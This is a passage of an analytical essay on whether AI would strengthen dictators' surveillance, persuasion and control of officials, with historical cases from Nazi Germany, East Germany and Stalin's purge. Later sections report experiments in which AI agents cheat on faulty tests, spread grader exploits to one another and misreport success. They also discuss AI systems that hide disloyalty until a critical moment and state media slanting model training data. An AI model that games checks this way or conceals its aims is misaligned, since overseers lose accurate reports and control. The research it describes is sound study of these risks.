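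A ruler might not mind arresting innocent people. Stalin's police did so to fill their quotas. Pan argues that Chinese officials also tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone, and that this has led to mass internment. False positives are therefore a reason to expect cruelty, but they do not make control impossible.

The ruler could also test the flagged people again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, false alarms fall quickly.

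| Number of tests a person has failed | Conspirators flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9,900 | 999,900 |
| Two | 9,801 | 9,999 |
| Three | 9,703 | 100 |

After three tests, almost everyone still on the list is a conspirator, but this assumes that the tests' mistakes are independent, which they probably would not be. Every test that relies on phone data will flag someone who has stopped using a smartphone because she dislikes it, however many such tests the police run. A test based on different evidence, such as a conversation with an informer, would help more, but it takes human labour.

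A government may have enough police to do that work. If an officer spent an hour on each of the 1,009,800 people flagged by a single test, the work would occupy about 500 officers for a year, and China has about two million uniformed police. It would be much harder if the government repeated the test every day and got a million new alarms each time, because it would then need more than 125,000 full-time officers.

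A government may not need to find every conspirator, either. Suppose it tunes the test to catch only half of them but wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. Its list then has 5,000 conspirators and about 10,000 innocent people, and it can investigate them all. Conspirators know one another, so those it catches could lead it to many of the rest. The Gestapo usually needed only a handful of informers to break a resistance group.

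Building a test that accurate is the harder problem. To learn what conspirators look like, an AI needs reliable examples, and a state that extracts confessions by force does not have them. The AI would instead learn to recognise the sort of people the police arrest. The arithmetic also applies only if the conspiracy already exists. Most of the people in the streets of Leipzig in 1989 had not been planning anything, so even a perfect test could not have found them a month earlier.

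Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at finding people whom the police already suspect. It can match a face in the street to a photograph on file. But this ability has not given Iran's regime total control. The regime installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, and in January 2026 millions of people still protested in all 31 provinces. It survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

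### What a ruler is willing to hear

Accurate information is of little use to a ruler who ignores it. Nazi leaders had fairly frank secret reports on the public mood, and Stasi officers knew in 1989 that discontent was spreading. AI could produce such reports faster and in more detail, but leaders could still fail to act on them.

Rulers sometimes want bad news, at least about their subordinates. Farrell and colleagues cite research from 2013 suggesting that China removed online complaints more slowly than outsiders expected because the leadership learned something useful from strong criticism. They think a growing emphasis on social harmony and on protecting senior officials has made this tolerance harder to maintain. Xi has shown some awareness of the problem. Officials in his campaign against rural poverty improved their figures by pressing people to leave remote villages for crowded city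 flats, where some became poor again. Xi worried that numerical targets would be a bad guide to later progress.

A ruler can more easily accept a report that officials have cheated than one that people hate the ruler's own policy. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. The leadership could exempt a private system from these rules, but engineers would still have to decide how frank to make it. If it reported that people hated the ruler's policy, the engineers could be in as much danger as an official who wrote the same report.

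Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that a system built on bad data can also make its output look authoritative, so leaders mistake measurement for knowledge. A mayor who wrote that at least 60 per cent of his district disapproved of the 1938 pogrom was plainly guessing. If a computer estimated 61.3 per cent from what frightened people had written online, the figure might be less reliable but more convincing.

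### How well AI persuades

If a government cannot find out what people think, it might instead change what they think. Language models have greatly weakened one reason for doubting this, which Farrell and colleagues gave in 2022. They argued that algorithms which could barely get shoppers to switch between similar products were unlikely to overturn people's political beliefs.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI was still reliably more persuasive. It was also more than three times as effective as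 professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI's persuasive advantage came largely from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. This suggests that the AI was using ordinary persuasion in very large quantities and had no special power over the mind. A government would still benefit, because it could use AI to hold such conversations with millions of people at once.

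Other studies also find that AI can shift political opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

People in these experiments agreed to take part and gave the persuader their attention. A propagandist working in secret cannot count on that, but a government that argued openly could demand it, for instance by requiring people to discuss politics with a chatbot at work or school. Even so, the experiments are weak evidence that AI could win people over to a whole ideology through the months or years of personal contact that Amodei describes.

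Knowledge about the target seems to add less to AI's persuasiveness than one might expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that neither tailoring them to the reader nor letting the reader talk with the AI did much better than one generic message. Margaret Roberts cautions that targeting could still matter for a few important people even if its average effect is small.

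In the study *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalised conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but conversations intended to strengthen those views failed to do so. If that holds more widely, AI persuasion would help a ruler who only wants opponents to stay at home, because people who doubt their views are less likely to risk arrest. It would be less useful for producing committed believers. Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes were in danger when their own elites lost faith, and a tool that mainly weakens belief would not restore that faith.

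Pan doubts that the large experimental effects will carry over to real politics, because people have limited attention and competing parties in an election would all use the same tools. This is a good argument about democracies, but an autocratic government can silence its competitors, so its citizens might hear only one side. Even then, the government would have to overcome what citizens knew from experience. Nazi propaganda worked best when it built on beliefs people already held.

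### Shaping what the models say

A government can also influence opinion by affecting what AI systems say when people ask them ordinary questions. Roberts compares the present to the time when there were only a few television channels, because many people now get their answers from a small number of models. China blocks ChatGPT and regulates the domestic alternatives, so it controls most of what its citizens can easily consult.

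The Chinese state's influence also reaches models that it does not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six connected studies. The researchers searched a large public collection of Chinese text, of the kind developers use to train models, for passages that matched news the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection, which is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the matches in the training data.

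Commercial models had evidently learned from such material. Given the first ten words of a distinctive twenty-word phrase from state media, they completed it in between 3 and almost 10 per cent of cases.

To test whether this changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 articles the model answered that China was a democratic country. Training on other Chinese news about similar events had a smaller effect, which suggests that the scripted wording itself made a difference.

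Commercial models' answers were consistent with training on the same kind of text. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges chose the Chinese answer as the more favourable 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language than in English if the country's press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated the work on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

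No single study establishes the cause. The comparison between countries is a correlation, and the extra training came at the end, when text may affect a model more than it would if mixed in from the start. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. They think the influence has so far been largely unintentional but expect governments to exploit it.

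American models may also apply foreign restrictions to people outside the countries that impose them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found signs of this in tests of ten commercial models and called it "censorship-by-proxy".

None of these studies measured whether the slanted answers changed anyone's opinion. A slight bias in a factual answer may have little effect on people who already hold an opinion. But someone asking about an event for the first time has no opinion yet, and may have no other source to check the answer against. A government could have more success keeping young people from learning about a massacre than persuading witnesses that it never happened.

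If a government succeeded in using AI to shape what people think, it would find it harder to learn what they really think. Propaganda that fills the training data also gets into the models the police use, unless their developers take care to keep it out. And if citizens learn from a chatbot which opinions are normal, they may repeat them whether or not they believe them, so surveillance would pick up opinions that the government itself had spread.

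## Whether AI would end a ruler's dependence on officials and their rivalries

A government that knew exactly what its people thought would still need someone to act on that knowledge, and until now governments have had to rely on people for this. Amodei thinks people's reluctance to carry out repression has limited it, and Davidson and his co-authors think AI could make those people unnecessary. We can judge how much their reluctance mattered from two unusually well-documented events, a massacre in Poland in 1942 and a demonstration in Leipzig in 1989.

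### The policemen at Józefów

In July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 men from Hamburg, received orders to round up the 1,800 Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The American historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day from criminal investigators' interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), he describes men who seemed unlikely killers. Their average age was 39, most were working class, and they came from one of the least Nazi cities in Germany.

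At dawn their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the task with tears in his eyes and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and ten or twelve others followed. More dropped out after the shooting began. Some asked a sergeant for other work, some loitered by the trucks, and some fired past their victims. But most of the men in the firing squads kept shooting until the end. In his book on the battalion, *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in 2024), Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men did not become killers.

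Those who refused usually suffered little for it. Some got extra guard duty or missed promotion, but a lieutenant who had asked for a different assignment the day before the killings went home to Hamburg that November and later rose in rank. Browning writes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a single case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity, because a man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and looked like a coward. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* recounts the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen's argument that the policemen killed because they believed, like most Germans of the day, that exterminating the Jews was just. Neither explanation gives Amodei's premise much support, since on Browning's account the men killed despite their horror, and on Goldhagen's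 they had little reluctance to overcome.

Trapp had men to spare, so the refusals did not stop the massacre. If the operation needed 300 of his 500 men, 200 could have refused without saving anyone.

The regime then made refusal less likely by dividing up the work. In later operations, auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps usually drove the Jews from their homes onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. The policemen guarded the perimeter and felt hardly any responsibility. Browning compares this with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In the standard version, two-thirds kept obeying even when the shocks seemed to cause extreme pain. Only 30 per cent did so when they had to force the victim's hand onto an electric plate, but almost everyone obeyed when they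 had only a supporting task.

Machines would therefore have added little to Hitler's capacity for mass murder in Poland. They would have saved labour, since Odilo Globocnik had orders to clear the ghettos around Lublin but had to improvise the units to do it. Some policemen said that when nobody was watching them closely, they had not shot people who were hiding or trying to escape. Drones that recorded every target would have prevented such small evasions. Investigators looking into a massacre twenty years later would also have had no policemen to question, only whatever records the drones' owner had kept.

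### The crowd in Leipzig

East German police showed little reluctance to use force against a crowd of up to about 4,000 in Leipzig on 7 October 1989. They broke it up with batons, dogs and a water cannon, detained 210 people, and locked some of them in horse stables for more than 24 hours, according to *October 7, 1989*, a page by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the city's former Stasi headquarters.

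For the demonstration two days later, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi troops and factory militiamen. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle describes the preparations in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999). Erich Honecker, the party leader, had telegraphed his district chiefs to stop any further riots at the outset. The police expected up to 50,000 people and had practised breaking up the march. More than 70,000 came, about nine for every member of the security forces. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched their arrival on a live television feed without sound.

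Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking the march. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the Politburo, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed the station. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* adds that Honecker was unavailable by phone and that Hackenberg revoked the order on his own initiative.

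Some of the men were also unwilling. Five militia units turned out at 40 to 58 per cent strength, because about half the militiamen had stayed at home or joined the other side. But none of these accounts describes soldiers refusing a command to fire. *9 October in Leipzig* attributes the withdrawal to the huge crowd and the lack of orders from Berlin to intervene.

Armed drones would have made up for the missing militiamen and the shortage of police. They would not have made Krenz decide sooner, but his decision might not have been needed. Hackenberg already had an order to prevent the demonstration, but he asked for confirmation, and the order lapsed when none came in time. A ruler could instruct machines to carry out such an order unless someone cancelled it, and they would then act if nobody answered the telephone.

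Amodei's premise holds better for suppressing a large crowd of a regime's own citizens than for killing a despised minority. Even with crowds, neither rulers nor protesters can be sure whether security forces will refuse to shoot. Iran's forces shot demonstrators in large numbers in January 2026. Machines would probably strengthen a regime's effective domination more than its capacity for mass atrocity, which regimes had without them.

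### Stalin's purge with a prediction tool

*The Great Terror on steroids* considers what would have happened if a machine had chosen the victims of Stalin's purge. It imagines that in July 1936, just before he began his campaign against supposed Trotskyists in the Communist Party, his officials had a tool like those some police forces use to estimate who is likely to commit a crime. It changes nothing else, so any difference from the real purge can be attributed to the tool.

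The imagined tool is a neural network, a program that finds patterns in examples. It learns from thousands of profiles of communists around the world, compiled from party archives and from the autobiographical sketches that members usually had to write. Each profile is labelled "trustworthy" if the member obeyed the party leadership in a crisis, or "untrustworthy" if the member opposed it. The network learns how birthplace, jobs, travel, foreign contacts and dozens of other details relate to these labels. Officials can then enter any Soviet member's profile and see which group it resembles.

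In the real purge, officials began with lists of people whose records looked suspicious, and the police interrogated them to find accomplices. The tool could cover every current and former member, and it would work quickly once clerks had compiled the profiles. Since the police would no longer need interrogations to choose their victims, they would force fewer confessions, and one arrest would seldom lead to several more. The study concludes that the tool would probably have reduced the terror significantly.

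That conclusion is doubtful, because the number of arrests would depend on the threshold score, which Stalin would choose. If the profiles covered two million people and the police arrested the 5 per cent with the highest scores, they would arrest 100,000, about as many people with party connections as they arrested in reality. Stalin also wanted confessions to use in show trials as proof of a conspiracy, and a list of scores would not have given him an account of a plot.

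According to the study, many errors would probably remain. Members lied in their sketches, and party leaders had files doctored to hide dissent. Foreign parties had different ideas of disloyalty, and some may have labelled members untrustworthy for supporting Stalin before he had won power. Profiles from abroad would also lack some of the best clues in Soviet ones, such as whether a member had lost relatives during collectivisation. Nobody could check the predictions, because a person the police had shot could never prove loyal.

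Officials would face new dangers as well. They could not explain to Stalin why the network had picked one man and spared another, so he might accuse them of blaming a machine for their own choices. He might also come to distrust the network itself, suspecting that enemies in the police had altered a few details in the files to change its results.

The study conjectures that Stalin would probably have preferred the purge he carried out even if the tool had worked. Party members had to take an active part by watching and accusing one another. Survivors shared responsibility for the crimes and felt something like gratitude to the leadership, bonds that a purge run by a machine would not have created.

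This is plausible, but Stalin could have let the tool choose the victims and still made their colleagues denounce them at a meeting. Complicity is also valuable mainly to a ruler who needs his subordinates. If AI systems controlled a ruler's army and police, he would have less reason to care whether party members felt bound to him.

The study deliberately assumes a tool that can only assign scores, and many of the errors it lists follow from that. Current AI models can do far more. A language model could read a member's sketch, compare it with his letters and his colleagues' sketches, and point out contradictions. Officials could tell it in ordinary words what to look for, so it would depend less on foreign examples. It could also question suspects and write a reason for each arrest.

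This would deal with the missing Soviet clues and perhaps with some of the lies. But the reason a model writes down may not be the real basis for its choice, and no model could learn who was a Trotskyist if the word meant whatever Stalin wanted it to mean. A general model might also bring back the worst feature of the real purge, the invention of conspiracies. If a language model were asked for a conspiracy, as Mironov was in Western Siberia, it could fabricate one for every region in an afternoon, with consistent dates and convincing letters.

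### Would loyal machines compete?

If a ruler did replace his ministers, police chiefs and their staffs with AI systems that were all loyal to him, some of the rivalry found in the Nazi state would disappear, depending on what had caused it.

*Career rivalry* is the easiest to remove. Unlike Philipp Bouhler, who feared losing a task to a competitor, an AI system has no salary, rank or family to protect. But developers train AI by rewarding output that scores well, and a ruler who kept expanding whichever systems impressed him would be selecting in much the same way. After enough rounds, he would have replaced ambitious officials with systems that shared one of their most damaging habits, impressing him without necessarily serving him.

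*Overlapping mandates* cause two kinds of conflict. Some offices quarrel because nobody knows which is in charge, and a central system could settle that at once. Others compete for scarce resources. Albert Speer wanted workers whom other officials also wanted, and even perfectly selfless officials would have clashed over them. Two AI systems would have the same problem if one had to build as many tanks as possible and the other had to finish the motorways, because both would need the same steel. Even if both were loyal to the ruler, they could not work out from that alone how many kilometres of road a tank is worth. A ruler who stated his priorities could leave the calculation to a machine, but Hitler often avoided stating his.

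A ruler who knew that his AI systems were loyal would have no reason to divide and rule. If he only hoped they were loyal, he would want one system to check another, as Stalin had Gosplan and the NKVD report on the same ministries. Two copies of one model would be poor checks on each other because they would share the same faults. He would need systems from different developers, and each developer would want him to rely on its own system and distrust the other's. Their competition for his favour would be much like the rivalry among Nazi and Soviet officials.

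AI could help most with *the leader's limited attention*. An AI system could read every draft, answer routine questions as the ruler would, and talk to thousands of officials at once. Access to the ruler would then matter less, and an official like Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's Reich Chancellery, would not have to beg for an appointment. But the system could not relay a decision that the ruler, like Hitler, preferred not to make.

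Delegating decisions to AI would also shift the ruler's dependence from officials to the AI systems. If the systems made a million decisions a day, and the ruler spent one minute checking one in every thousand, he would need almost 17 hours a day. He could have another system do the checking, but he would then have to trust that system.

### An AI for every agency

Governments are unlikely to replace all their officials at once. Existing agencies will probably get AI first and use it for their own purposes. In 2025, for example, many Chinese police bureaus each announced their own DeepSeek systems. Agency heads would then still compete over careers, mandates and access to the ruler, and they would have better tools for doing so.

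A Soviet ministry that hid spare capacity from the planners had to keep its false figures consistent across hundreds of factories. AI would make that much easier, but it would also help the planners compare the figures with electricity use and rail freight. The ministry would still have an advantage wherever it controlled the meters. The outcome would probably vary by industry, and a ruler might know more about his steel output than about his mines.

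A ruler could forbid his agencies to run their own AI systems and put everything under one central office. That would end a good deal of duplication, but whoever maintained the central system would become the most important official in the country. Stalin could play his economic ministries off against Gosplan, but if only one office had been able to read the data, he would have had nobody else to ask whether its reports were true.

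### When the subordinate is a machine

A ruler who replaced all his officials with AI could still have a principal–agent problem, because the agent does not have to be human. Suppose he tells an AI system to reduce unrest and judges it by the number of incidents in police reports. The system could lower that number by keeping incidents out of the reports instead of reducing the unrest. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is judged.

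*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, pick up cheating from one another. It ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

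Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

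Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer examined the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially before anyone had accepted a cheat. In one set of trials, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

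Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents kept silent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

This resembles Soviet "paper fulfillment," in which factory managers who feared for their careers or lives had to report that they had met impossible targets. The agents had to pass an impossible test, but they had nothing similar at stake. Loyal machines with no private interests could therefore still send a ruler false reports of success if he rewarded results that honest work could not produce. And an inspector who published the false reports he caught might teach other agencies' systems how to write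 them.

The experiments differ greatly from government, though. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A ruler whose systems behaved like that would be told when his targets made no sense, as Stalin seldom was.

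Less controlled cases suggest the same. The technology site tbreak describes a September 2026 paper on a swarm of 100 research agents. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, a trick for fooling the automatic grader spread through their shared library, and they used it to pass the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fake solutions, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strong such contagion is. In one incident, the agents that found a message board of exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

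A ruler would also have to worry that someone who builds or maintains an AI system might secretly make it serve someone other than the ruler at a critical moment. Earlier good behaviour would not prove the system loyal, because a disloyal system, like a disloyal general, might behave well until then.

AI disloyalty poses a different risk from disloyal generals because copies of one system would probably all be loyal or all be disloyal. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 commanders, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. He will almost certainly have some traitors, probably about ten, and the loyal commanders can deal with them. If he replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI system that has the same 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the expected number of traitors is still ten. But there is now a 99 per cent chance that he has none and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are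 traitors, with no loyal commanders left to stop them.

He could reduce that chance by using several different systems, though this might bring rivalry. Either way, he would depend on the people who could inspect and repair the machines, unless he trusted other machines to do it.

### A supplier that said no

Most governments get their most capable AI from companies, which may have their own views on how to use it. The clearest dispute so far took place in a democracy. In 2024, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that national security agencies used Claude extensively for critical work such as intelligence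 analysis.

Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company enforced these limits through its contracts and safeguards built into the models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March he declared that using Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered that Anthropic's products be removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

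Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August, a federal judge set aside the department's designation of Anthropic as a risk. Thayer (2026) objects to the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and defends the department, arguing that a military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

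In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was two to one, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the exclusion (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Any ruler who put AI in control of his army would also worry about whether it was predictable and whether he could trust its supplier.

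The dispute is evidence that replacing soldiers with AI can give someone else the soldiers' power to refuse. A few executives could withhold something the department wanted. Some of the limits were also built into the models, so a new contract alone would not have removed those. Nor could the department stop using Claude immediately.

But a supplier that refuses, like the men who stepped out at Józefów, can prevent little if others are willing. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reports that the department had already signed an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI and was close to one with Google. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits similar to Anthropic's, but such reluctance would have stopped the department only if every firm with a good enough model had shared it.

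A dictator could do things the department did not, such as arrest the executives, seize the model and have his own engineers retrain it. He would then need the engineers, and he could not replace them as easily as Trapp replaced a policeman who felt ill. A ruler who bought his systems from a foreign company would be weaker still, since he could not arrest anyone there. AI companies could have the bargaining power that Neumann saw in German heavy industry, at least until a ruler learned to do without them.

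### Rivalry that hurts only the victims

A ruler with AI would thus probably still face false reports, systems that worked against each other and suppliers he could not fully trust. These problems would not necessarily make his subjects safer. Rivalry between Nazi agencies hampered the war economy but hastened persecution.

AI systems could reproduce the rivalry between officials. Suppose ten regional police forces each use an AI system to list enemies of the state, and the ruler praises whichever list is longest. If the first region names 1,000 people and each later region names a fifth more than the one before, the tenth names about 5,200. Each system only needs to produce what the ruler rewards, without any hatred or ambition, and the others might imitate one accepted list of invented enemies. The process would fail to identify real conspirators, but the regime could still arrest everyone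 on the lists.

AI could also write the files, confessions and reviews in seconds. The accusations would be just as false, but AI would remove the delays that sometimes came between an accusation and a death under Stalin, such as the months that albums of cases spent waiting in Moscow.

This argument has limits, because some friction harmed the rulers. False intelligence and the arrest of capable people weakened the Soviet Union as war approached, and Germany needed coordinated production to fight the war Hitler had started. If AI systems misled a ruler about his enemies' strength or his own, he might lose a war and his power with it. But his defeat would help his subjects only after the harm was done, and a ruler with no strong enemies might never be defeated.

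More obedient enforcers would not necessarily make a ruler more restrained. Stalin ended the Great Terror with one memorandum, and a ruler with obedient AI systems could stop a purge just as quickly. But he would first have to want to stop it, and the reports that might change his mind would come from the same systems that had identified its targets.
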